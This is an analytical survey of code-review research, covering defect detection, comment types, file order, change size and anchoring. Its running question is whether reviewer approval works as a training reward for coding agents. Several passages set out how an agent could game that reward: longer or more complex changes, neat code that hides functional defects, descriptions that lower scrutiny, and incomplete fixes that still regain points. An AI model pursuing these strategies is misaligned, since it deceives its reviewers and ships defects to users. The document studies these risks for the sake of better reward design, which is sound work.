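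Nobody assigned the reading speeds either. A programmer might read quickly because she is tired or behind schedule, and either could make her miss defects at any speed. Adjusting for her general ability doesn't remove these day-to-day differences. The adjustment is still worth making, because an earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), found that programmer ability and program size both had significant effects on quality. Years of experience, often used as a stand-in for ability, did not. Paulk also found that teams can hold reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended speed.

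### Open-source records

Open-source projects do not log escaped defects, but their histories show which files programmers later had to repair. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) used those repairs as a substitute in *Does Order Matter?*, the largest study of the kind so far. They collected 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects in five programming languages and checked whether each changed file was later part of a bug fix.

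The risk of defects was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones, whereas it should rise steadily with size if long reviews hide defects. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that many small pull requests are repairs to troublesome files, which need more repairs whatever the reviewer does.

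Later bug fixes are a loose measure of the defects that reviewers missed. Of the files listed first in a pull request, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Reviewers are unlikely to have overlooked a defect in more than half of these files. Files that programmers change often are involved in more bug fixes for that reason alone, so most of the figure probably reflects how heavily a project uses a file. The difference between the first and the thirtieth file also partly reflects the size of the pull request, because only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth.

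Rahman and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the comments. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files reduce the odds by about 60%. If a file in a two-file pull request has a 50% chance of a comment, a file in a twelve-file one has a chance of about 29%. On average, reviewers would then comment on between three and four files instead of one, but would leave more than eight without a comment.

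This may well be because reviewers' attention is spread thin, but a twelve-file pull request may also include several files in which only a function name changed, leaving nothing to comment on. The number of comments is a poor guide to safety in any case, because files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult code, which is also the code most likely to break.

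Rahman and colleagues also cite work by McIntosh and others, who found that review coverage, the share of changes that go through review, correlates with software quality. Some effect is to be expected, because review can't catch defects in changes that nobody reviews. But a project that reviews nearly everything may also test more and employ more careful programmers, which could explain part of the correlation.

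Earlier studies mostly agree that size makes review harder. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes dos Santos and Nunes, who found in 2017 that larger patches did worse on every outcome they used as a sign of effective review. It also cites studies in which larger patches received more comments and went through more rounds of revision. These findings are compatible, since reviewers can raise more objections to a long diff and still miss a larger share of its problems. Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, which is looser than SmartBear's guidance.

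In the six open-source projects studied by Rigby and colleagues, patches went through considerable selection before any review was recorded. The projects required contributions to be small, independent and complete, and reviewers did not want patches that mixed unrelated changes. Developers chose which patches to review, usually in their own area of expertise, and the study included only patches that received a response. A large patch in the data is therefore one that somebody was willing to read despite the policy, perhaps because it was important or its author had a good reputation. Its reviewers may also differ in expertise from those of a small patch, and earlier research on inspections treats expertise as the most important predictor of how well a review works.

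### A figure of 66% to 75%

These records lack a detection rate, but an online textbook chapter appears to supply one. *Modern Code Review*, on Tobias Dürschmid's website, states that reviewers detect 66% to 75% of all defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. The chapter credits this figure to a study of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects.

That study is Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues (2025), *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale*. According to its abstract, the researchers used automatic classification to score the pull requests' quality on six software engineering competencies. They then had language models rewrite pull request descriptions and asked 38 software professionals to judge the results. The numbers of pull requests and projects match the textbook's, but the abstract contains no defect count and no result for changes of 200 to 400 lines.

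Even if the figure has a sound source, it describes where reviewers found defects, not what share of all defects they caught. Suppose a project's code contains 1,000 defects and reviewers find 100 of them, 70 in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. Then 70% of the detected defects come from that size range, while the detection rate is 10%. The 70% might only mean that the project submits most of its code in pull requests of that size. It shouldn't be used to support a size limit, much less to estimate what share of defects reviewers catch.

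### From missed defects to approval

None of these studies randomly assigned change size or reading speed. Their records can show that size, speed and defects are correlated in real work, across far more changes than any experiment could include. Testing whether size itself causes reviewers to miss defects requires giving comparable reviewers the same defects in changes of different sizes, as some experiments do. From the records alone, it seems likely that reviewers who read fast miss more defects, and plausible but unproven that reviewers in general miss a larger share of defects in long diffs.

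Even if reviewers do find a smaller share of the defects in longer changes, approval may not reward an agent for writing them. Suppose every hundred lines contain one defect, and reviewers find each defect independently, with a probability of 60% in a 100-line change and 20% in a 1,000-line change. They then have a 40% chance of missing the one defect in the small change. Their chance of missing all ten in the large change is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Reviewers are therefore more likely to object to something in the large change, even though they are worse at finding each defect in it.

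The effect on training therefore depends on which approval the developer rewards. If only changes approved on first review earn a reward, the large change does worse. If the agent can correct the defects reviewers found and still earn the full reward when the project merges the result, the initial objections don't reduce its reward. The large change is then merged with eight of its ten defects on average, whereas ten small changes with the same total amount of code would be merged with four in total.

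## Review records on what reviewers comment on

Reviewers' comments are evidence about which kinds of defects they miss. Researchers have sorted thousands of comments by hand, and far more of them concern naming, documentation and structure than wrong behaviour. The comments alone don't establish the usual conclusion that reviewers attend to style instead of logic. If that conclusion is right, an agent trained on their approval would learn to write neat code whether or not it worked. But records of security defects that reviewers missed suggest a different division between the defects they catch and those they miss.

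### What the comments are about

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by students. They counted as a defect anything the reviewers agreed was a departure from quality, for a total of 388 at the company and 371 among the students. Maintainability issues, which they call "evolvability" defects, made up 77% of the true defects at the company and 85% among the students.

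"Style" is a poor name for most of the maintainability issues, since only about 10% concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. At the company, about a third concerned documentation and naming, and 55% concerned structure, such as duplicated code or a function in the wrong module. Structural flaws slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers working on the worse-structured of two equivalent programs took 28% longer to add features and 36% longer to fix errors.

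Besides surveying Microsoft's programmers, Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 comments from 200 code review discussions there. Improvements to code that already worked accounted for 165 comments, and the second most frequent category was questions and answers about what the change did. Only 78 comments were about defects. Of these, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple slips such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out remarks that the code's author acted on without replying. Those remarks may be more useful. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) found that 88% of comments without a reply were useful to the code's author, compared with 51% of longer discussions.

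In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues classified the changes that authors made to their code during review rather than the comments they received, because authors can ignore comments and fix problems that nobody mentioned. They examined more than 30 projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed all of it: ConQAT, which measures software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Comments had prompted 78% to 90% of the changes. When a change could count as either functional or maintainability-related, Beller and colleagues classified it as functional, so they probably didn't understate the functional share.

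The best-known figure is that about 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect. It comes from *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a two-page summary of a talk about reviewing at Microsoft, which also reports that at least 50% of comments concerned maintainability. The summary doesn't give a sample size or explain how the comments were sorted. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* still cites the 15% as evidence that reviewers give little feedback on defects.

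*What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023) uses a larger documented sample of 2,500 comments from the open-source project Nova. It reports that 19% of the comments were functional, but the functional categories it lists add up to only about 10%.

| Study | Items classified | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Defects, without false alarms | 23% | 77% |
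| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Defects, without false alarms | 15% | 85% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | All comments | 14% | 29% |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, random tasks | Changes during review | 19% | 81% |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, latest tasks | Changes during review | 25% | 75% |
| Beller and colleagues, GROMACS | Changes during review | 31% | 69% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | All comments | 15% | at least 50% |
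| Turzo and Bosu | All comments | 10% or 19% | about 59% |

The figures vary partly because researchers counted different sets of comments. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample, defects make up 14% of all comments but 32% of comments about defects or improvements. The often-quoted ratio of 75 to 25 leaves out questions, praise and discussion, while the 15% figure includes them.

### A share of comments is not a detection rate

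The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* prompted a rebuttal, the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*. The post argues that the 15% figure is misleading because it doesn't measure what share of defects reviewers find. Its analogy is that only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancer cases. Similarly, reviewers could find most defects even if only a small part of what they write is about defects.

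The share of comments on each type of issue reveals little about how well reviewers detect that type. For example, reviewers of a hundred pull requests might write 12 comments on functional defects and 36 on maintainability issues, the familiar 25% and 75%. If the code contained 15 functional defects and 180 maintainability issues, the reviewers caught 80% of the functional defects and 20% of the maintainability issues. If it contained 60 functional defects and 45 maintainability issues, the same comments would mean that they caught 20% of the functional defects and 80% of the maintainability issues.

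The first case is plausible because programmers usually test their code before review, which removes functional defects but not bad names. The programmers in both groups that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had tested their code first. The two researchers suggest that reviewers in an earlier experiment found a larger share of functional defects because the code had been tested less.

The rebuttal's calculation doesn't support its conclusion that more than half of reviews would include a comment about a defect. It assumes an average of four comments per review. If 15% of comments are about defects, that makes 0.6 defect comments per review, so the proportion is 60% if no review has more than one. If each comment independently has a 15% chance of being about a defect, the proportion is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, and it is lower still if the defects cluster in a few bad changes. None of these figures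 is a detection rate. The post also cites a 2003 book for the claim that review finds a further 60% of defects. That figure is closer to a detection rate, but it doesn't describe the tool-based reviews at Microsoft that Czerwonka and colleagues were discussing.

The paper's text makes a more qualified claim than its title. It says that reviews often do not find functional defects serious enough to block a change, which would also be true if most changes had no such defects.

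Counting comments also gives every comment the same weight. If a reviewer of the delivery repair made three comments about naming and one about the forgotten invoice program, 75% of the comments would be about maintainability, but customers would care only about the one on the invoice program. When Turzo and Bosu asked OpenDev developers to rate how useful different kinds of comment were, reports of missing or wrongly implemented functions averaged 4.4 out of 5, and comments on layout averaged 2.9.

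Interviews support the usual conclusion better than the counts do. A senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird about "quite a few" reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed security problems. Others complained that reviewers look for easy errors. Bacchelli and Bird considered whether the submitted code might have needed more small improvements than repairs, but thought it more likely that reviewers did not understand the changes well enough. In their survey, programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. This plausibly explains why reviewers miss difficult defects, but does not show how many they miss.

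*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports a related finding by Thongtanunam and others that reviews of defective files tended to discuss maintainability rather than function. A selection effect alone could produce this pattern, because developers probably fixed the functional defects that reviewers raised, which made those files less likely to count as defective.

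The mix of comments also depends on what a reviewer thinks is worth mentioning. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 75.9% of the comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, concern function, almost exactly the reverse of the human ratio. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated reviewers comment much less than people on design, documentation and maintainability. CodeRabbit may find more functional defects than people do, or it may just comment less on things like naming.

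### Familiar reviewers and useful comments

Czerwonka and colleagues also report how often developers found review comments on their changes useful. When reviewers had never seen the part of the code being changed, developers considered only 33% of their comments useful. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the share was about 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. The share of useful comments also fell as changes included more files, and the drop was noticeable from about 20 files.

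Bosu and colleagues report similar figures. They had seven developers rate the usefulness of comments on their own code, and judged another 844 comments themselves. They then trained a classifier and applied it to 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The classifier relied mainly on whether the code's author later changed the code within one line of the comment. It classified 65.5% of all comments as useful, but only 32% to 37% of those from people reviewing a file for the first time.

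A low share of useful comments does not necessarily mean a low detection rate. Newcomers ask more questions, which counted as not useful because they didn't improve the code, while a correction to a variable name counted as useful. A newcomer could therefore find every defect in a change and still have a low share of useful comments because they also asked how the code works. The effect of experience may not be general either, since Turzo and Bosu found no significant link at OpenDev between a reviewer's experience with a file and the usefulness of their comments.

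### Security defects that reviewers missed

Records of missed defects are more direct evidence of reviewers' blind spots. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) collected records of both caught and missed security defects in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires review of every change. They searched the comments in about 400,000 reviews for security terms, read the matches, and identified 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. To find the misses, they traced 239 security defects that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews that had approved those changes.

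| Kind of security defect | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Faulty synchronisation of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 | 11% |
| Incorrect calculation, such as of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Faulty checking of input | 9 | 72 | 89% |
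| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |

These percentages are not true miss rates, because this is a case-control study and the overall proportion of misses depends on how many caught and missed cases the researchers collected. Comparing categories is more informative, but that comparison may also be skewed. The search may have overlooked some successful reviews of input checks, because a comment like "check that this isn't negative" contains none of the search terms, while an objection to a buffer overflow almost certainly contains one. Nobody files a security report about a dangerous function that slips through review and never causes trouble, so those misses go uncounted. These biases alone are unlikely to explain differences as large as 5% against 95%.

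Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines, and to miss those that require running the code or understanding much more of it. If so, whether reviewers catch a logic defect depends on how much of it the diff shows. They usually caught wrong buffer sizes, which are functional defects, but would tend to miss the forgotten invoice rule. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* draws a similar distinction between commenting on naming or documentation, which a reviewer can often do from the diff alone, and finding a functional defect, which takes an understanding of the whole change and its behaviour. Reviewers do sometimes catch less visible defects. Errors in synchronisation can be hard to see, and Paul and colleagues attribute the reviewers' success with them to the project's expertise. Some of the company reviewers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's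 study even found defects in code that was not under review.

Paul and colleagues then tested which features of a review predicted whether reviewers had caught the security defect. The strongest predictor was the number of directories the change touched, and the odds were lower when there were more of them. The odds were 4.55 times as high for bug fixes as for other changes, so if reviewers caught 40% of the security defects in other changes, they would catch about 75% in bug fixes. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file did better, but those who had done the most reviews overall did worse, perhaps because they were tired or hurried. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. These are all correlations, and it would take experiments to find out whether telling reviewers to look for security defects helps.

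### A reward built from comments

A developer who wanted a more detailed signal than approval could deduct a point from an agent's reward for every comment a pull request receives. If 75% of comments concern maintainability and the rest concern functional defects, an agent would avoid three quarters of the deductions by eliminating only maintainability issues, but one quarter by eliminating only functional defects. At first, the reward would therefore mostly favour clear names, accurate documentation and tidy structure. Teams want these things, so learning them is not reward hacking in itself. It does harm if the agent neglects correctness to achieve them, or if reviewers trust tidy code more than they should.

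As training makes the agent's code tidy, most of the remaining comments and deductions would concern function. A developer could speed up this shift by running automatic checkers before the review. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which tools could have accurately detected 38% of the defects. The developer could also weight the comments. If a functional comment loses the agent ten points and any other comment loses it one, functional defects account for 250 of every 325 points deducted, or 77%.

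However, weights have no effect on a defect that nobody comments on. If the reviewers at Chromium OS provided the reward, the agent would learn to avoid dangerous functions but might learn little about checking input. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments. All of these would earn the full reward, whether the reviewer had checked the code carefully or barely looked at it.

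Deducting points only for useful comments, as Bosu and colleagues define them, would keep the agent from losing points for false alarms and praise. It would also ignore reviewers' questions, which may be a sign of careful review. Paul and colleagues cite work on Chromium by Munaiah and others in which reviews with less inquisitive discussions were more likely to miss a vulnerability. A useful comment also doesn't guarantee a repair. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that the author may respond with an incomplete fix, or someone may later undo a good one. If the developer restores the points as soon as the agent edits the line in question, the agent recovers as many points for an incomplete fix as for a complete one.

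## Experiments on size, complexity and reading order

Review records rarely show how many defects the code contained, but researchers who seed defects for an experiment know the number. They can also randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same defects under different conditions, such as a different order of files. If the detection rates differ by more than chance would explain, the condition must be the cause.

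### What seeded defects measure

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) took one small and two large changes from jEdit, an open-source text editor. The large changes already contained three functional defects, and the researchers added sixteen more. The defects ranged from misspelled messages to a possible stall in code that runs several tasks at once. A defect counted as found if a reviewer's remark was in the right place and could have alerted the code's author to the problem.

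A detection rate measured this way is exact for the known defects, but it depends on which defects the researchers chose. The same reviewers would have scored higher with more misspellings and fewer stalls. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of what people catch at work, and differences in the rate between conditions are more informative.

Seeding also makes the review less realistic. Baum and colleagues' reviewers had never contributed to jEdit, could see only the changed code and the methods around it, and were told to look only for functional defects. The defects were also unusually dense, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Reviewers who expect errors probably look harder than usual, but reviewers who don't know the software miss things a colleague would notice, so the results could overstate or understate how well reviewers normally find defects.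 *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) criticises earlier studies for often using small changes from unknown systems, with no real purpose and no contact between author and reviewer. Its researchers instead observed reviewers thinking aloud, which is closer to normal work but doesn't provide a known number of defects.

### Longer changes

Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, completed Baum and colleagues' three reviews in a median time of 84 minutes. They started with the small change as a warm-up and then reviewed the two large ones in random order. The percentages, densities and speeds below are calculated from the average numbers of defects and minutes.

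| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Known defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Found-defect density, per 1,000 lines | 57 | 6 | 15 |
| Lines read per hour | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |

The three changes contained different defects, so the overall rates are not a fair test of size. Baum and colleagues therefore compared only one type of defect, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, a method for moving a column expects the old position and then the new one, but the call supplies the new one first. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 noticed this. One of the large changes contained two such swaps, which 19 and 16 reviewers noticed. In 45 comparisons, a reviewer noticed the swap in only one of the two changes, and in 43 of these it was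 the small one. The effect size, Cohen's g, was between 0.41 and 0.5, and its maximum possible value is 0.5.

Tiredness explains little of this difference, because reviewers noticed the swaps in the large change about equally often whether they reviewed it second or last. However, the swap in the small change may have been easier to check. The small change was also less complex, and the experiment was not designed to separate the effects of size and complexity.

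These results support the idea, already plausible from the records, that reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in long diffs. They also show that found-defect density can mislead. From the small change to change A, the density fell to about a ninth, while the detection rate fell only from 59% to 35%. Most of the drop in density came from change A having fewer defects per line, which the researchers had largely determined. A chart like the one behind the Cisco size limits would have shown the whole ninefold drop.

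The reviewers also read the large changes much faster than the small one. Change A contained a lot of moved code, which people can reasonably skim, but the reviewers also read change B more than twice as fast as the small change. People may therefore find a smaller share of the defects in long changes partly because they hurry through them. In the small change, reviewers read about 219 lines an hour and found 59% of the defects, which is close to the share Kemerer and Paulk found for programmers who read their own code at a similar speed.

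Review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects a person found in total. An extra fifteen minutes across the three reviews corresponded to about one more defect, though some of that time may have gone into writing up the additional defects. Still, reviewers spent an average of 30 minutes on whichever large change came first and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the next and found 3.0. Giving reviewers more time might therefore help a team catch some of the missed defects, even if the changes stay long.

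As in the earlier calculation for a 1,000-line change, a lower detection rate does not mean the large changes would have passed more easily. Reviewers found more than three defects in each on average, so most reviewers would presumably have asked for corrections. If the author had then fixed every reported defect, about six would have remained in each large change and about one in the small one.

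### Splitting a change in two

The usual remedy for a large or mixed change is to split it. Di Biase and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 professional developers and students. Each participant first added three features to JPacman, a small arcade game used for teaching, to get to know the program. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and moved a method shared by all the enemies. Half of the participants received the changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each purpose. The code contained three seeded defects, so the 14 reviewers in each group could find at most 42, counting each reviewer's finds separately.

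| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the changes into two pull requests did not measurably help reviewers find defects. The detection rate was slightly lower with the split, at 40% compared with 48%, but the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Only one participant found the third defect in either version. Splitting also made no significant difference to how well participants understood the purpose of the changes.

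The reduction in false alarms is the only significant result among these four, and it is based on seven comments. Di Biase and colleagues chose not to adjust for multiple tests. A common adjustment for the three counts in the table would require a p-value below 0.017, which this result does not meet. Still, a plausible explanation for the reduction is that reviewers with separate pull requests more often looked up the surrounding code before judging a change, as the screen recordings showed. One reviewer of the combined version wanted to "fix" a method in the mistaken belief that only one class used it.

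These results don't conflict with those of Baum and colleagues, because splitting regrouped the code without changing how much there was to read. The combined change was also only about as long as Google considers reasonable. Splitting 1,000 lines into ten reviews on different days might help much more, but this experiment did not test that.

With fewer false alarms, reviewers would probably reject fewer correct patches. Splitting changes could therefore make approval a better training reward even if reviewers found no more defects.

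### Defects that span several places

The swapped values are a delocalised defect, one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several parts of the code. Paul and colleagues' security records suggested that reviewers tend to miss defects that require understanding much more than a few lines. Baum and colleagues' averages support this only for the more complex of their two large changes.

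| Detection rate | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delocalised defects | 76% | 35% | 21% |
| Other defects | 50% | 35% | 41% |

In the small change, reviewers found the delocalised defect more often than the others, probably because the call and the method it used were only a few lines apart. In change B, which was shorter than change A but had more complex logic, reviewers found delocalised defects only half as often as others. Each change had only one to three delocalised defects, so these rates depend heavily on the particular errors. The results suggest that having to look in two places is a problem mainly when the places are far apart or the logic connecting them is difficult.

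Baum and colleagues expected working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, to matter most for delocalised defects. After the reviews, 45 participants took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores correlated with the number of delocalised defects they found (Kendall's τ = 0.24), but not with the number of other defects (τ = −0.01). A τ of 0.24 means that when two reviewers differed on both measures, the one with the higher memory score found more delocalised defects in about 62% of cases. Many people with high scores still missed most of these defects, so choosing reviewers with good memories would help only a little.

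The code on the page contained everything reviewers needed to find the seeded defects. In the delivery example, the forgotten invoice rule was outside the diff, so a reviewer would have to think of looking for it. Defects like that are probably even harder to find, and this experiment didn't include any.

If memory is a limit, showing related parts of a change next to each other should help. Baum and colleagues had proposed a theory of good reading orders based on this idea. They tested it by showing each participant the two large changes in different kinds of order, some of which grouped related parts while others scattered them. The results leaned in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant.

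The experiment may have been too small. Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the warm-up review completed the rest. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, so ordinary reviewers might have lower detection rates on long changes.

### Position in the list of files

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. In a study of real reviews that Bacchelli (2022) summarises in a talk, more than half of the reviews began with the first file. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs.

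Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, looked for an effect of file order in both review records and an experiment. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files shown earlier received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of lines added, whether a file contained tests, and other differences. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post that analyses the same data, estimates that comments fall by about 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file would receive about half as many comments as the first.

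In the experiment, 106 developers reviewed a change of five files, each about 50 lines long. Nobody told them that the first and last files each contained a defect. One was a corner-case error much like the original delivery bug. Customers with membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so level 2 got none. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one case in a list of cases. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then doubled it. The researchers swapped the two files for half of the developers.

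When the file with the corner-case error came last, the odds of finding the error were 64% lower than when it came first. If 60% of reviewers found it in the first position, about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the missing "break". Rahman and colleagues say that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found, which confuses odds with probabilities and omits the defect that showed no effect.

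A missing "break" interrupts a visible pattern, so a reviewer may notice it even when skimming, whereas finding the corner-case error requires comparing the code with its documentation. This could explain the difference, but it is a guess, because there was only one defect of each kind. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers lose attention or exhaust their working memory. Declining attention fits better, because the corner-case error was confined to one place, and Baum and colleagues found almost no link between working memory and defects of that kind. Participants also spent significantly less time viewing the last file than the first.

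Rahman and colleagues' records weakly support the same conclusion. Programmers later had to repair files at the end of long pull requests only slightly more often than files at the start. A large effect on some defects and none on others would produce a small average effect like this. Comments decline much more steeply down the list of files than repairs increase, so the drop in comments probably overstates how much less review protects the later files.

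A coding agent has little opportunity to learn from this blind spot, because a project's structure largely determines file names and therefore file order. Fregnan and colleagues propose that tools show the most problematic files first, or that authors tell reviewers where to start. The second remedy depends on the author pointing reviewers to the difficult parts, which a reward for approval gives an agent no reason to do.

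### Complexity and the acceptance of wrong revisions

The seeded-defect experiments above measured what reviewers found, but an agent's reward depends on what they accept. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They studied code revisions, which are proposed replacements for code that a reviewer has commented on. On GitHub, people can accept one with a single click. The researchers suspected that when code is complex and reviewers are unsure, they rely more on rules of thumb and on whatever solution they have already been shown.

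Each of 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a revision proposed for it. The code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination. The researchers also controlled whether the revision was correct, so they could distinguish what they call over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one).

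When reviewing single revisions, participants accepted incorrect ones more often if the code was complex. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but that does not indicate how large it was. The result agrees with the records of Paul and colleagues, in which reviewers were less likely to catch security defects in changes that touched more directories. Participants were assigned the complex version at random, so the experiment also shows that complexity itself can cause reviewers to accept wrong code.

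The increase may have occurred because reviewers were less able to recognize wrong revisions, or because they became more willing to accept any revision. In the second case, they would also accept more correct revisions.

Which reason is right matters for training, because an agent gains from complexity only if complexity raises approval overall. Complexity might also make reviewers warier of correct revisions, which would reduce or cancel the gain. Wen and colleagues found that their model's programs became less readable after training on approval, so this kind of training can increase complexity in practice.

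These decisions also resemble the later stages of a pull request, when an agent answers a reviewer's comment with new code. If the agent's developer rewards merges that follow such corrections, the reward depends partly on whether reviewers check the new code properly. When the code is complex, reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong answer to a justified comment.

The human or AI label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions or on the effect of complexity. Labels may still make a difference. If half of the participants under each label judged an incorrect revision, that is about 96 people per label, few enough that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The experiment also tested only the label, not whether the mistakes AI systems really make are harder to notice than human ones.

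*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from experiments with such labels as mixed and dependent on the task. If the label has little effect on how carefully people read, the blind spots found with human-written code should also apply when reviewers know that an agent wrote the change.

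## Experiments on what reviewers are told before they read

Before reading a diff, a reviewer has usually seen the author's name, a description of the change and perhaps another reviewer's comments. Any of these could affect what the reviewer looks for and how carefully. The Cisco records don't show whether authors' notes make reviewers less careful. This matters for training because a coding agent writes its own descriptions and can easily vary them. If some kind of description lowers the detection rate without annoying reviewers, a reward for approval would favour it.

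### Anchoring in judgements of code

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward information they saw first. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the share of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates depended on the number the wheel showed, although it was irrelevant to the question. Later research found that anchoring affects experienced people too.

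Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, tested whether a task description has this effect on judgements of code. Their 206 students and 50 professionals each read a short description of a Java method, then saw the method and rated it from 1 (very easy to understand) to 10 (very hard). Some descriptions included a rating of 3 from an expert system, others included a rating of 8, and the rest included no rating. The expert system was fictitious. Each participant saw either an easy method, which checks whether a text mixes uppercase and lowercase letters, or a hard one, which finds the longest palindrome in a text. The averages below combine students and professionals.

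| Average difficulty rating | Told "3 out of 10" | Told nothing | Told "8 out of 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy method | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Hard method | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

The hint had a significant effect overall, about two fifths as large as the effect of which method people saw. Ratings of the hard method followed the expected pattern, but ratings of the easy method fit it less well, because people who received no hint rated that method hardest. Wyrich and colleagues suspect that code has to be fairly complex before a hint can change the ratings much, because ratings of simpler code bunch at the low end of the scale.

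Rating code is a different task from finding defects in it. The participants had been told that the code was free of bugs, and nobody tested whether they understood it. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues did test understanding in an earlier experiment, *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020). They showed 43 students three Java methods with an invented difficulty score, which was 4 for one group and 8 for the other. The students, who knew that the code might contain bugs, had to work out what each method should return for five inputs according to its documentation, and what it actually returned. Those who saw the 8 rated the same code as much harder to understand, by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score had no detectable effect on the students' speed or on how many answers they got right.

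Noticing where code departs from its documentation is a large part of review, so this result is somewhat reassuring, as it suggests that an anchor can change people's opinion of code without changing what they notice in it. But the students had to calculate outputs, which required them to read carefully, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without calculating anything. An experiment with 43 people could also easily miss a moderate effect on accuracy. And a changed opinion may be enough to affect approval if reviewers spend less effort on code they expect to be simple.

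Existing code can be an anchor too. Wyrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen and Parsons in which developers wrote database queries from scratch or by modifying an existing query. Those who modified one were faster, but their queries were less accurate and they were more overconfident about them. A reviewer who starts from an agent's proposed solution is in a similar position, but has to judge the solution rather than adapt it.

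### Pull request descriptions

No published experiment appears to measure directly how a pull request's description changes the detection rate. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) states that nobody had empirically investigated how descriptions affect the effectiveness of review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier controlled experiments on code review, none of which varied the description.

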